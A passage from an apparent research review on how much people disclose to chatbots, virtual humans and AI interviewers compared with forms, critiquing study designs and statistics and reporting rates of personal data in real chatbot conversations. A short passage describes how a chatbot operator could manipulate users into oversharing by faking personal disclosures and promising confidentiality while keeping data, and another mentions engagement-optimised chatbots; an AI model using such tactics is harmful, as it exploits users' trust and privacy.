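| Second study (126 people) | Not used | 1.05 | 1.21 |
| Second study, milder symptoms (64 people) | Not used | 0.17 | 0.53 |
| Second study, more severe symptoms (62 people) | Not used | 1.95 | 1.92 |

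The first study lost five soldiers' data to technical failures, which left 24 soldiers. The averages correspond to 6 symptoms on the official form, 8 on the anonymous form and 19 in the interview with the virtual human, out of a possible 72. The differences between the interview and each form were statistically significant (p = 0.01 and p = 0.04).

With so few people, however, the 11 extra symptoms in the interview could have come from as few as four soldiers. The published test statistic implies that either a few soldiers accounted for most of the change, or some reported fewer symptoms to the virtual human than on the anonymous form.

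The change in wording is a more serious problem. The official form asked only about nightmares or unwanted thoughts in the past month, and only if they were caused by an experience that was "frightening, horrible, or upsetting". The virtual human asked, "Can you tell me about any bad dreams you've had about your experiences", and then mentioned thoughts that keep going through your head. Her question set no time limit, did not require a terrible experience, and was worded as if there was something to tell. A soldier could truthfully answer "no" to the form and still have a bad dream to describe. Another person said they tried to leave situations early and not talk to "those people". The coders counted this as avoidance, though it may have had nothing to do with a trauma.

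Every soldier also met the virtual human after filling in the anonymous form, which may have prompted them to think about symptoms that they then mentioned aloud. Lucas and colleagues accept they cannot rule this out. They think order is unlikely to explain the difference from the official form, since some soldiers completed that form last, but they had no dates to check this. Albright and McMillan (2018), in *Virtual humans*, add that an interview gives people longer to search their memories than a short questionnaire does. They recommend large trials that randomly assign different people to each format. Their editorial is otherwise very enthusiastic about the study, and both had a financial interest in the technology, Albright as an employee of Kognito, a company that makes simulated health conversations, and McMillan as a paid consultant to it.

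The anonymous form made almost no difference, which is surprising because in a much larger study by Warner and others, soldiers who answered anonymously reported two to four times as many mental health symptoms as the official results showed. Warner's anonymous group consisted of volunteers, who may have had more symptoms to report, and the 24 soldiers in Colorado may have been too few to show the effect. The Colorado soldiers also knew that the researchers would see their official answers. Anyone who had denied nightmares on one form had a reason to deny them again when the same question came up within a couple of days. The virtual human worded its questions differently, which may have made it easier to give a different answer.

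In their second study, Lucas and colleagues removed the difference in wording by asking identical questions in the anonymous form and the interview. They recruited 132 veterans and serving troops in 2014 and 2015, and 126 completed both. The gap between the two shrank from 0.46 symptoms per person to 0.16, or about one extra symptom for every six people, and was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.08). The wording may not account for the whole drop, because the two studies' samples were quite different. Judging by the standard errors, only about 15 to 20 of the 126 were still serving, so most had no military career to protect by hiding symptoms.

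The second study did show a clear difference among people with milder symptoms, which Lucas and colleagues take as a sign that virtual humans can find cases that questionnaires miss. They may be right, but they grouped participants by their scores on another questionnaire. Someone who plays down their symptoms on one form will probably do so on the next, so the "milder" group would include people whose anonymous scores were also too low. The interview would then seem to uncover hidden symptoms even if it was no better than a form on average. People in this group had also reported almost no symptoms on the anonymous form, so their scores had much more room to rise than to fall.

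Neither study tested whether rapport made the difference. Lucas and colleagues infer that it did because, in their view, the form and the interview were equally anonymous. That is debatable, since being on video should have made people more careful. The interview, unlike the form, also let people answer in their own words. The second study seems to have kept the yes-or-no boxes even though the question now began "Can you tell me about", so someone might have ticked "no" because they did not want to talk about it. A virtual human that asked the same questions without nods or sympathy would have been a better test of rapport.

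### Chatbots and web surveys

The view that chatbots get more out of people than web surveys do is often based on two papers. According to Zarouali, Araujo and colleagues, in *Comparing chatbots and online surveys for (longitudinal) data collection*, Kim, Lee and Gweon (2019) found that a chatbot reduced "satisficing", which means giving an acceptable answer without thinking about the question. Xiao and others (2020) found that an AI-powered chatbot drew more informative, specific and clear answers to open questions. These findings show better answers, but they do not show that people disclosed anything they would have kept off a form, since an answer about a favourite film can also be specific and clear.

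Studies that count words have the same limitation. *Sharing Secrets with Agents*, by Buckley, Nurse and colleagues, describes an experiment by Bhakta and others (2014) in which people wrote more words when simple chatbots asked them about sexual health, drug use and plagiarism than when an ordinary survey did. Buckley and colleagues point out that this may show greater engagement, which is not the same as revealing more sensitive information. Length is a poor measure of sensitivity. In their own survey of 491 people in Britain, the item rated most sensitive was a password, which is usually a single word.

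Zarouali and colleagues then found the opposite for length. They randomly assigned 304 people in the Netherlands to answer daily questions about the news through either a Skype chatbot or a web survey for two weeks in late 2020. Each day's questions began with an open one about the most important news topic. On the first day, answers averaged about seven words, and people using the chatbot wrote about two words fewer than those using the web survey. The gap widened over the two weeks. Zarouali and colleagues think people were writing as they would to a friend on a messaging app, where short replies are normal. People also found the chatbot less enjoyable and less secure than the web survey.

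Yet people in the same survey admitted more to the chatbot on another question. *Chatting about the unaccepted* (2023) reports that the survey asked every second day whether people had used news sources "that you wouldn't tell everybody about". Among the 193 who answered at least twice, chatbot users said yes on 36% of the days and web users on 15%, a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations, which is large for this subject. The paper's main significance test uses the wrong number of participants, but a later analysis with the right number gives a similarly clear result.

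So people wrote less to the chatbot but admitted more. Rapport is unlikely to explain this, because participants felt less human contact and less intimacy with the chatbot than with the web survey. The gap in admissions also narrowed over the two weeks, whereas growing rapport should have widened it. Novelty may have played a part. People may also think more about a question that appears alone in a chat window than about one on a web page, and more of the chatbot group did pass an attention check (62%, against 50%).

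Saying yes was a minor admission. Participants did not have to name the source, which could have been a conspiracy site or a celebrity gossip page. *Chatting about the unaccepted* does not show which format produced more accurate answers, because nobody recorded what participants had read.

Schick and colleagues found no difference in how people answered questions about mental health and alcohol. They had 146 young adults, mostly students, answer the same questionnaires on paper, on a website and to a chatbot, in varying order. The chatbot could make small talk and showed three moving dots while it "typed". The average score on one distress scale was 19.4 on paper, 19.8 on the website and 19.7 with the chatbot, and the alcohol scores were 3.42, 3.40 and 3.43. The chatbot took about twice as long as the website, and people found it harder to use than paper.

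This experiment also tested whether a chatbot revives the fear of being judged. Participants felt more of a human presence with the chatbot than with either form, but they did not describe themselves more favorably to it. Schick and colleagues also told half of them that the research team would review their answers immediately and might follow up, and this made no difference either. However, the chatbot scored only 2.7 out of 7 for human presence, so a more humanlike one might still make people self-conscious.

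The design made matching scores likely. People had about a minute between formats, and many must have remembered their earlier answers and repeated them. Schick and colleagues therefore also compared only the first format each person used, and again found no difference. But that left fewer than 50 people per format, enough to detect a fairly large effect but not a small one. The students were also mostly healthy, and people with little to hide will give similar answers in any format.

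Taylor, Melvin and colleagues conclude in *To Bot or Not to Bot?* that a chatbot can collect more sensitive data than a form, but their figures do not show this. They offered 253 people a choice between a friendly chatbot and one of two online forms, all with the same questions about subjects such as debt, family conflict and drugs. More people chose the chatbot, so it collected more data in total. But 17 of the 126 people who used the chatbot (13%) admitted to taking illegal drugs, compared with 23 of the 127 who used a form (18%).

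People chose their own format, so neither figure is good evidence of the chatbot's effect. Most of the chatbot's users were under 40, for example, and the groups may have differed in how many people took drugs. Thirteen people who described themselves as non-binary used the chatbot, while none used either form. A chatbot might therefore reach people who would never have filled in the form, even if each person discloses no more to it. Testing this would require a trial in which researchers invite people to use either a chatbot or a form, chosen at random, and count how many respond.

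### AI interviewers

Recent trials of automated interviewers have mostly tested whether a machine could stand in for a clinician. In *Technology-mediated screening interviews for youth mental health*, Mlakar, Šafran and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 106 psychiatric patients aged 10 to 19 to a psychiatrist, a chatbot on a tablet or a humanoid robot controlled by a hidden operator. All three asked the same ten open questions, and the patients answered aloud. Patients interviewed by the psychiatrist were more satisfied, especially with the communication, but all three groups were about equally willing to repeat the interview. Experts who watched the recordings rated the three kinds of interview similarly on most points.

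These results may be encouraging for clinics that have too few psychiatrists, but they don't show whether patients tell a chatbot more than they put in a form. None of the patients answered the ten questions on a form, and the trial measured satisfaction and clinical value, not how much patients disclosed. The chatbot also followed a fixed script, because Mlakar and colleagues prioritized safety and predictability over flexible conversation.

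None of the experiments here that compared a chatbot or virtual human with a form used a large language model. Schick's chatbot could return a greeting, but then it repeated its question. The virtual human that interviewed the soldiers could ask them to say more, but that prompt would have suited almost any answer. Another trial did include both language-model chatbots and a form, but it tested chatbots instructed to extract personal data, so it is weaker evidence of what people would tell an honest interviewer.

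Unlike a form, a language model can ask a question that depends on what the person has just said. If a man who drinks a bottle of wine a night is asked how much he drinks and answers "not much", a form has to accept it. A chatbot could ask what he had with dinner yesterday. He might then mention the bottle, or he might feel interrogated and close the chat.

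## What makes people disclose more or less?

Chatbots vary too much for there to be a single answer to whether people confide in them. Some talk about themselves, express sympathy and remember earlier conversations, while others only ask questions. Users also vary in how shy or lonely they are, and in what they think will happen to their words. Researchers have tested several of these differences, but often with fewer than a hundred people per version, so the size of most effects is uncertain.

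### Reciprocity

People tend to share something personal after someone confides in them. A woman who hears about her neighbour's divorce may mention her own marriage, partly because saying nothing would seem cold. Psychologists call this reciprocity, and a chatbot can imitate it by describing made-up personal experiences.

*Intimate Exchanges* (Moon, 2000) found that reciprocity and the order of the questions both affected how likely people were to reveal intimate information to a computer. *Designing Conversational Agents to Promote Self-Disclosure and Behavior Change* (Lee, 2021) tested whether the effect of reciprocity lasts. For four weeks, people kept a journal with a chatbot that disclosed a lot about itself, a little or nothing. The most open version described deep feelings and experiences during small talk about subjects such as holidays, before it asked anything sensitive. People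 disclosed more deeply when the chatbot disclosed, and this lasted throughout the study. They also felt closer to it and enjoyed the conversations more.

Lee later had the chatbot introduce a mental health professional, whom the users never met. After sharing with the professional, people in each group kept disclosing to the chatbot as deeply as before. Adding another reader doesn't seem to have made them more guarded, though a professional who might help is among the least threatening readers.

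In *Discovering Chatbot's Self-Disclosure's Impact on User Trust, Affinity, and Recommendation Effectiveness*, Liang, Shi and colleagues (2021) measured reciprocity one reply at a time. They had 372 people chat with a text chatbot about films and about COVID-19. One version stated only facts about itself ("I remember watching Titanic"), another added opinions and a third added feelings. A fourth matched whatever level the user had reached. A program then classified each reply as factual, opinion, emotional or none of these. In the film conversations, people gave deeper replies after an opinion or a feeling than after a fact, and in the COVID-19 conversations each step up by the chatbot brought deeper replies. But as the chatbot disclosed more, users' most common level was usually one or two below its own.

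Liang and colleagues describe the reciprocity as strong, but their own statistics suggest that it was weak. They used chi-squared tests, and a chi-squared value grows with the number of replies even if the pattern stays the same. Dividing by the number of replies, N, gives a fairer idea of strength:

V = √(χ² / N).

V ranges from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one, and by convention 0.1 is small. For the comparison of feelings with facts in the film conversations, V = √(28.31 / 1788) ≈ 0.13. For the other three comparisons, V is between 0.08 and 0.13.

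Even these figures may be too high. The program that classified each reply also took the chatbot's previous message as input, so an emotional message could have made it more likely to label the reply as emotional. It also counted exclamation marks and words like "wow" as emotion, though answering one exclamation mark with another discloses hardly anything. Liang and colleagues grouped the replies by what the chatbot had just said rather than by which version each person used. The chatbot's more emotional remarks may have come with questions that invited emotional answers regardless of its tone.

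Reciprocity may also change how specific people are. In *Self-Disclosing Chatbot*, Park, Park and Seo had two chatbots ask students the same questions about academic stress, but one chatbot shared worries of its own first. Students named the causes of their stress more concretely to that one. The stress levels assessed from its conversations also agreed better with a standard questionnaire. Agreement within one point was 0.94, compared with 0.86 for the other chatbot. This is a rare check on accuracy, but the questionnaire also relies on students' own answers, so someone who played down their stress both times would count as accurate.

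People probably disclose more when a machine does, given these results and Kleinert's finding that people disclosed slightly more to partners who had disclosed more. The effect within a single conversation looks small. Lee's result suggests it could matter more over weeks, because a slightly deeper conversation every day adds up.

### Empathy and formality

Researchers have tested empathy more often than any other feature. *Effectiveness of Communication Competence in AI Conversational Agents for Health* (Qin, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reviews 31 experiments on health chatbots without faces or bodies. Eighteen tested empathetic replies, six tested chatbots that disclosed things about themselves, and others tested features such as humour or small talk. Qin and colleagues pooled 25 of the experiments, with 4,525 participants, to measure the effect of more skilful communication by a chatbot.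 They used Hedges' g, which is similar to the d used earlier but corrects for small samples.

| Outcome | Average effect (g) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| How people rated the chatbot | 0.45 | 0.24 to 0.66 |
| Psychological outcomes, such as stress | 0.49 | 0.19 to 0.78 |
| Use of the chatbot | 0.11 | −0.05 to 0.26 |
| Health outcomes | 0.18 | −0.13 to 0.50 |

Qin and colleagues grouped the amount people disclosed with other measures of use, such as whether they intended to use the chatbot, rather than reporting it separately. They counted disclosure to a mental health professional as a health outcome. The figure of 0.11 is therefore not an estimate of the effect on disclosure alone, which could be larger or zero.

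The pooled results show that people can like a chatbot much more without clearly using it more. They may also like it more without disclosing more to it. In Ho's second experiment, validating replies improved people's reactions, but disclosure depended on the label. Meng and Dai (2021) tested a partner that offered emotional support and described its own stressful experiences, but Qin and colleagues cite that experiment for its effect on stress. It is better evidence about whether such a partner comforts people than about whether they tell it more.

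The underlying experiments are not very strong. Qin and colleagues judged that only one of the 25 had a low risk of bias, and that 11 had a high risk. They also searched only for work published through 2023, so we can learn little from the pooled experiments about the chatbots people use now.

*Self-Disclosure and AI Conversational Agents in Healthcare Contexts* should be more directly useful because it pools studies of disclosure itself. The researchers presented it at a conference in June 2025, but the public abstract does not list the factors they found to affect disclosure or give effect sizes.

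Empathy could also raise disclosure by keeping people talking for months, which a short experiment would miss. For *Engagement-Optimized Care*, Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 Americans who used general chatbots for emotional support, eight of whom also kept diaries for four weeks. Participants described chatbots that agreed with them by default and repeatedly ended replies with another question. One complained that the chatbot "won't let you have the last word". A person who answers even some of these questions will say more than they had planned. But the study included only regular users, so it cannot show how many people an agreeable chatbot puts off.

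A warm, chatty manner may be a disadvantage with some subjects. *Does Chatbot Language Formality Affect Users' Self-Disclosure?* (2022) reports two experiments. In one, people who were asked for sensitive health information found a formal style more competent and more appropriate. In the other, a chatbot talked to people about flossing, and those who did not floss every day gave better answers when it was formal. They had something to admit, and a formal chatbot may have seemed more like a clinic than like an acquaintance who might disapprove. However, a better answer is not necessarily a more candid one, and a difference in one subgroup can easily be due to chance.

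### Names, faces and voices

Human-like cues, such as a name, a face or a voice, could increase disclosure by making a chatbot seem better company, or reduce it by reminding people of being judged.

Even a chatbot's name may affect how much people disclose. Liu (2019), in *Trust in human or machine?*, introduced the same health chatbot as "Sam", "Assistant No.1" or "Chatbot", and found that people's stated willingness to disclose differed with the name. The data did not support the explanation that some names inspire more trust.

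Stock, Schlögl and Groth (2023), in *Tell me, what are you most afraid of?*, tested whether a chatbot's picture affects how much people disclose. They randomly assigned 178 people, mostly under 35 and from German-speaking countries or northern Italy, to a chatbot with a stylised photo of a woman, a drawing of a robot or no picture. All three chatbots used the same wording. Earlier experiments had found that people disclosed less to a human face, so Stock and colleagues expected people to disclose least to the chatbot with the photo.

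People who saw the photo of the woman wrote longer and deeper answers to only one of the four open questions, which asked what they were most scared of. Their answers were about 0.6 standard deviations deeper than with the robot drawing and 0.4 deeper than with no picture. The picture made no clear difference on the other three questions, which were about time with friends, disliked features of one's looks and the reasons for loving someone. Missing or evasive answers were most common among people who saw the robot.

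Four questions, two measures and three pairs of chatbots allow 24 comparisons, so about one would reach the usual threshold of p = 0.05 by chance alone. Correcting for this lowers the threshold to about 0.002. Only the difference in depth between the photo and the robot (p = 0.002) meets it, and barely. The experiment is reasonable evidence that a human face doesn't always inhibit disclosure, but weak evidence that it encourages it.

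The same experiment suggests that the photo also made people present themselves in a better light. Those who saw it claimed to have offered their seat to a stranger more often than those who saw no picture (p = 0.006). People were assigned to the chatbots at random, so the groups' actual behavior should have been about the same. The published figures imply that this comparison included only about 65 of the 112 people in the two groups, so it is far from conclusive. Still, it fits the earlier experiments on human-like chatbots and flattering answers, and a face may lead people to express more feeling while answering less honestly.

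Physical presence seems to matter less than one might expect. In a study by Laban and colleagues, participants said about as many words to a humanoid robot as to a smart speaker, which has neither a face nor a body. *Virtual humans elicit socially anxious interactants' verbal self-disclosure* (Kang and Gratch, 2010) cites an experiment by Bailenson and others in which people disclosed more through text than when they could see a face.

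Outside the laboratory, the cues usually appear together. Chiu and Foote (2026) interviewed 15 users of companion apps such as Replika, which offer a chatbot with a name, a personality and a memory. Several said that the chatbot's friendly manner led them to share more, sometimes by mistake. One contrasted a companion with ChatGPT, which they called "the very intelligent box that I put information into". These people had chosen an app designed for intimacy, so it is hard to know how much of the extra sharing came from the design and how much from what they already wanted.

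### Anonymity and the topic

Interviews suggest that people often hide their identity so that they can be open about their feelings, which may explain why feeling anonymous mattered in Croes and colleagues' experiment.

Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns*, interviewed 21 Americans who used general chatbots for mental health support. Ten disguised or withheld details, or took other precautions, and said this made them far more comfortable sharing emotions. One woman asked the chatbot to treat her as a 65-year-old character in a book. Some of Chiu and Foote's participants also gave false names or refused to share photos, but wrote freely about their health and families. One thought she could safely share any text because it could not really be traced back to her. That belief is risky because a long conversation can identify someone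 who never gives a name.

The effect of almost every other factor depends on the topic. In Stock's experiment, the woman's photo affected disclosure about fears but not about friendships, and formality helped disclosure about flossing mainly among people who neglected it. A designer who tested a chatbot on hobbies would learn little about how people would talk to it about debt or sex.

People also disagree about which topics are sensitive. One man told Kwesi and colleagues that hacking would worry him if it involved a credit card or his children's school. He was less worried about what he told the chatbot about his weight, although he had not wanted to burden his wife with it. A woman in the same study felt less safe the deeper she went into her feelings. Kwesi and colleagues use the term "intangible vulnerability" for the tendency to treat emotional disclosures as less valuable than financial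 or location data. People who do this may protect their card number but disclose emotional information that could hurt them more.

### Repeated contact

Conversations with a companion chatbot often become more personal over time. Several of Chiu and Foote's participants started with basic facts and shared more as the chatbot began to seem more human, especially if it remembered what they had said. At least two worried more about the company losing their conversations than about it collecting too much data. Chiu and Foote also cite research by Skjuve and others (2021), which included Replika users, for the idea that people may become less guarded when a chatbot feels like a close friend.

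Vecchione and colleagues found a similar pattern in people who had not sought a companion. Most began with work or school assignments and moved on to relationships, distress and even self-diagnosis without deciding to. One participant could not remember how the shift began, and noticed it only on realising that a conversation had been upsetting. Vecchione and colleagues call this "relational drift". A person's attitude to privacy when they sign up may therefore have little to do with what they disclose six months later.

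But both studies interviewed people who had kept using the chatbot. Suppose 100 people try a chatbot, 80 get bored and stop within a month, and the other 20 tell it more every week. Interviews with the 20 would suggest that disclosure deepens with time, even though most people who tried the chatbot told it almost nothing. Lee notes that people easily lose interest in chatbots, which has limited their usefulness in long-term programmes.

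Studies that follow everyone from the start give less support to the idea that time alone deepens disclosure. In the Dutch news survey, the chatbot's advantage in drawing admissions shrank over the two weeks, though being asked about the news every day gives people little reason to open up. Lee's participants sustained their deeper disclosure, but their chatbot was built to encourage it.

Novelty may also be wearing off for the public as a whole. Among the experiments Qin and colleagues pooled, the effect of a skilful manner on use fell by 0.04 for each later year of publication. They suggest people have got used to sociable chatbots or now expect more of them, but they urge caution because the experiments cover a short period.

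### Shyness and loneliness

If fear of judgement holds people back, shy people should benefit most from a partner that seems less able to judge them. Kang and Gratch tested this with 108 adults in Los Angeles. Participants imagined they were looking for a flatmate and answered ten intimate questions, including what they felt most guilty about and what their most common sexual fantasy was. The interviewer appeared on ordinary video, on blurred video or as a virtual human that nodded and shifted posture in response. Two other people rated how intimate the answers were.

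People with more social anxiety disclosed more to the virtual human. Social anxiety accounted for 19% of the variation in disclosure after Kang and Gratch controlled for self-consciousness. It made no detectable difference to how much people disclosed on either kind of video.

However, Kang and Gratch told participants that another participant controlled the virtual human, so the study didn't compare a machine with a person. They also told everyone that the interviewer would see them in the same form as they saw the interviewer. Those who met the virtual human therefore believed their own faces were hidden, while those on ordinary video knew they were visible. Shy people may simply have been relieved to think that nobody could see them blush.

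Each group had only 36 people, so the link between anxiety and disclosure could be anywhere from weak to strong. Kang and Gratch also analysed each group separately and didn't test whether the link was stronger with the virtual human than on video, so they didn't show that the virtual human makes a special difference to shy people. The experiment suggests that hiding their faces may help shy people to talk, and a text chatbot doesn't show the user's face.

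The evidence on loneliness comes mainly from interviews. Many of Vecchione's participants said they turned to a chatbot because they were isolated or did not want to burden their friends. One remote worker used Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, as a "pseudo friend". Another participant wished she had a person to talk to instead. These accounts show that people give loneliness as a reason for confiding in chatbots, but not that lonely people disclose more than others once they start. Lonely people may well have more conversations, which would add to the chatbot's records even if each conversation were no more intimate.

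### Mistaken beliefs about legal protection

Seven of Kwesi's 21 participants believed that health privacy law, such as the US Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), protected their conversations. HIPAA covers certain healthcare providers and their business associates, but not most general chatbots. One man reasoned that a chatbot with access to so much research should also have access to laws like HIPAA. A woman who had signed confidentiality forms with therapists assumed that the ChatGPT terms she accepted contained something similar.

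Seven out of 21 is a third, but in a sample this small the true share among users could be anywhere from about 15% to 57%, even if the participants were typical. Vague ideas were more common than definite mistakes, with 17 of the 21 having only a rough notion of how companies stored or used their data. Thirteen never read privacy policies.

These people might say less if they knew the law, though Kwesi and colleagues did not test that. Some participants who correctly doubted that the law protected them used chatbots for the same purposes anyway.

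### Why concern and knowledge predict so little

People who say they care about privacy often disclose a great deal, a pattern that researchers call the privacy paradox. Vecchione and colleagues likewise found that participants who knew a lot about companies' data practices were not reliably more concerned or more careful. With 18 participants, a correlation had to reach about 0.47 to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate link between knowledge and concern or caution. But there are good reasons to expect that link to be weak.

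People weigh the risk of confiding in a chatbot against the benefit, so measuring concern alone is not enough to explain what they disclose. Someone who cannot afford a therapist may confide despite being worried, while someone less worried may not because he can talk to a sympathetic brother. Of Kwesi's 21 participants, seven acknowledged that they might come to harm but felt that immediate relief mattered more, and ten described professional help as too expensive or otherwise out of reach.

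Privacy concerns can also change what people leave out without changing how much they say. The woman who posed as a character in a book was careful about her privacy, which let her talk more. In a study that counted words or rated emotional depth, she would appear to have ignored her concerns.

Disclosing more may also make people worry more. Someone who has told a chatbot about an affair has more to fear from a leak than someone who has asked it for recipes. If worry also makes people disclose less, the two effects can cancel out in a survey even though both are real. Lefkeli, Karataş and Gürhan-Canli found a related effect in two pilot studies and nine experiments with 2,887 people. Consumers trusted a brand less after disclosing information to an AI than after disclosing it to a human, but this distrust came too late to prevent the disclosure.

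Other people have given up on protecting their data. Five of Kwesi's participants thought it was pointless because companies would get the data anyway. One of Vecchione's participants decided that if companies were going to use her data, she might as well get some advice out of it. People can be both resigned and well informed, since those who know most about data collection may have the least hope of avoiding it.

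Finally, knowledge helps people only if they can act on it. Vecchione and colleagues point out that users can protect themselves only with the settings companies provide. Some used temporary chats or chose a company whose privacy promises they preferred, but they could not check what happened to their words afterwards.

### What a designer can control

Designers control most of these factors. They choose whether the chatbot talks about itself, how warmly or formally it replies, and whether it ends every message with a question. They also choose its name and picture, how much it remembers, and how soon it moves from small talk to sensitive subjects. They cannot make a user shy or lonely, but they can advertise to people who are, and they can correct a user's mistaken belief about legal protection or leave it uncorrected.

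An attacker who runs a chatbot has the same choices as an honest designer, including making up a personal disclosure so that users share something in return. Making people feel anonymous may be the most useful choice, because they can feel that way even if the operator knows exactly who they are. An honest designer can do this by not collecting names and by deleting the conversations, but an attacker can do it by removing the login page and promising confidentiality while keeping everything.

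## What do people tell chatbots in ordinary use, and what can be worked out from it?

To find out what people tell chatbots in ordinary life, researchers need conversations that people had for their own purposes, not ones they knew were set up for an experiment. The companies that hold these conversations rarely share them, so researchers have used ones that people posted online, shared in exchange for free access, or provided for a fee. These sources attract different people, and each team counted something different, so published rates of personal disclosure range from 8% to over 70% of conversations.

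### Conversations that people made public

Some of the first studies used ShareGPT, a website where people could post their ChatGPT conversations through a browser extension. *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?* (2023) reports that 106 of 200 coded conversations contained information that could identify somebody. The researchers may have chosen those 200 because they seemed likely to contain such information, in which case 53% is too high for ShareGPT as a whole. They thought people had written fairly freely, since many users of the extension may not have expected the website to make their conversations public.

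A larger collection, WildChat, came from a service that gave people free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 if they agreed to share what they wrote. For *Trust No Bot*, Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues (2024) sampled 5,000 English conversations from it, at most one from each IP address. They ran a commercial detector that looks for details such as names, addresses and account numbers, and had GPT-4 label sensitive topics. The detector flagged over 70% of the conversations, and almost 15% touched on a sensitive topic that such detectors miss, like drug use or sexual preferences.

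The 70% figure is a poor guide to how many people revealed something about themselves. The detector counted the names of organisations, sometimes mistook computer code for web addresses, and flagged names in stories, though these may be fictional. Nearly half of translation requests contained a detected item, and people often paste in other people's messages, so some of the disclosures concern third parties. The detector also missed important disclosures, such as one user's question about how much cannabis to put in a glass of milk, which it didn't flag because the question contains no name or number.

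WildChat's users were also unusual. They knew that others would see their conversations, which probably put some people off, but they didn't need an account, which may have attracted people who wanted to make requests anonymously. A few heavy users asked for so many stories that story writing was the most common task before Mireshghallah and colleagues limited the sample to one conversation per IP address.

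*Chatbot Confessions* (Mollaeefar, Van Landuyt and colleagues, 2026) found private data in 8% of 100,342 conversations that users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot had shared by public link. Search engines and web archives had picked up many of these links. The researchers used a language model to detect private data and left out public figures and well-known places, which helps to explain why their rate is so far below 70%. The rate was 7% for ChatGPT, 10% for Gemini and 37% for Copilot. The overall figure mostly reflects ChatGPT, which supplied 87% of the sample.

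Mollaeefar and colleagues regard 8% as a lower bound because it comes from conversations that people considered suitable for sharing. Health information made up less than 4% of the private data they found, and it is surely undercounted, since few people would send a colleague a link to a conversation about their depression.

In the longer conversations, 60% of the disclosures came in the last quarter. Mollaeefar and colleagues suggest that users gradually become less careful, but the timing may also depend on the task. Someone polishing a job application, for example, might add their address and phone number at the end because the letter is ready to send.

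### Donated conversations

For *Bowling with ChatGPT*, Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) asked people to donate conversations they had already had. European data protection law gives people the right to a copy of the data a company holds about them, and OpenAI's copy includes past conversations. The researchers paid 300 regular ChatGPT users in the United States and Europe $5 each for their histories, which contained about 138,000 conversations and 825,000 turns (a turn is one user message and one reply). Most donors had no reason to expect, when they wrote their messages, that a researcher would read them.

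GPT-4o checked each message for personal data as European law defines it, which includes names and financial details as well as specially protected subjects such as health and religion. It flagged personal data in 35% of conversations and 22% of turns.

It also labelled the role the user gave ChatGPT in each turn. When people treated it as a companion, over 35% of turns contained personal data, compared with 18–20% when they treated it as an adviser or an assistant. The gap fits the evidence that people open up to a chatbot that seems friendly and familiar. But only 14% of turns were companion-like, so these rates imply that roughly three-quarters of the turns with personal data came from people seeking advice or help with a task. Some tasks require personal data, such as writing a cover letter, which depends on the applicant's work history. Conversations about job searches, drafting emails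 and mental health often contained personal data, with the share above half for each of these topics.

The most common types of personal data were locations, details about family and friends, health, business or project information, and personal views and feelings. Karnam and colleagues give each as 11–13% of turns, which probably means turns that contained personal data, because the five figures add up to nearly 60% and only 22% of all turns contained any. If so, health information appeared in about 2.6% of all turns.

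When Karnam and colleagues checked a sample of 262 turns by hand, GPT-4o's labels for personal data were right 79% of the time. The true share of turns containing personal data would be about 1% if every error was a false alarm and 43% if every error was a miss. It is presumably well inside that range, since a classifier usually makes both kinds of error. The difference between companion-like and other use is more reliable than the overall rate, provided GPT-4o made similar errors in both.

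Disclosure also seemed to grow over time. Early on, 60–70% of participants disclosed something personal in a given month. The share rose after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and eventually passed 90%. Each person also disclosed a wider variety of personal data. Karnam and colleagues think people may have come to trust ChatGPT more, but heavier use could produce the same rise. If 35% of conversations contain personal data, someone who has three conversations in a month has a 1 − 0.65³ = 73% chance of disclosing something. With six conversations, the chance is 1 − 0.65⁶ = 92%. To show that people had become more open, the researchers would need to find a rise in the share of conversations or turns that contain personal data.

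Donors are not typical users either. Each had at least 100 conversations over at least 90 days, 61% were men, and 30% paid for ChatGPT. People with something to hide could decline to take part, or delete a conversation before they requested their data. The donors' heavy use and their willingness to share their conversations may bias the rate in opposite directions, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

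| Source | How researchers got the conversations | What they counted | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShareGPT | Users posted them | Identifying information, confirmed by hand | 53% of 200, possibly preselected |
| WildChat | Users agreed to share them for free access | Anything a detector flagged, including organisations | Over 70% |
| Shared links | Search engines and archives had copied them | Private details only | 8% |
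| Donated histories | Regular users sold them for $5 | Personal data under European law | 35% |

The donated histories are the best of these sources because they include conversations that people never meant to show anyone. Based on these histories, personal data is common in chatbot conversations, although most conversations contain none.

### What people say they have shared

Surveys can reach people who would never donate their conversations, though respondents may forget or hide what they typed. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (Tran, Lu et al., 2025) surveyed 300 American ChatGPT users. Of these, 82% rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive, a higher share than for emails or social media posts. Nearly half had discussed their health with ChatGPT, and over a third had discussed their finances.

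In *AI is from the devil*, Zufferey, Gaballah and colleagues (2025) asked people which of 20 types of personal data they had ever shared with an online chatbot service such as ChatGPT. The table shows how many had shared each type, both among people who used only online services and among those who also ran a chatbot on their own computer, which doesn't require sending their words to a company.

| Type of data | Online services only (138 people) | Also ran their own chatbot (122 people) |
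|---|---|---|
| Physical health | 61% | 82% |
| Family and relationships | 49% | 75% |
| Mental health | 46% | 80% |
| Wealth | 38% | 64% |
| Sex and dating | 32% | 60% |
| Passwords and other account credentials | 8% | 17% |

People who also ran a chatbot of their own told online services more than people who didn't, even though half of them gave privacy as a reason for running it. This is probably because they were keener on chatbots in general. Over 70% of them used online services daily, compared with 42% of the other group. Some may also have misunderstood the question about running their own chatbot. In the screening survey, 36% of people who used online services said they did, which seems very high for something that takes some technical skill.

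Zufferey and colleagues point out that people who never shared something were not necessarily trying to keep it private. Most respondents were not worried about a chatbot knowing their religion, but many had never mentioned it, presumably because it never came up.

DuckDuckGo's *The AI Privacy Problem* (August 2026), which surveyed nearly 2,000 American adults, is the survey most relevant to the popular idea that people confide in machines. Among respondents who used AI, 32% said they had told a chatbot something they had kept from a close friend, parent, colleague, doctor or therapist. The figure was 56% among self-described enthusiasts, and 43% among parents, compared with 25% among users with no children at home. DuckDuckGo has an interest in the subject because it sells privacy products, and it promotes its own private chat service alongside the results.

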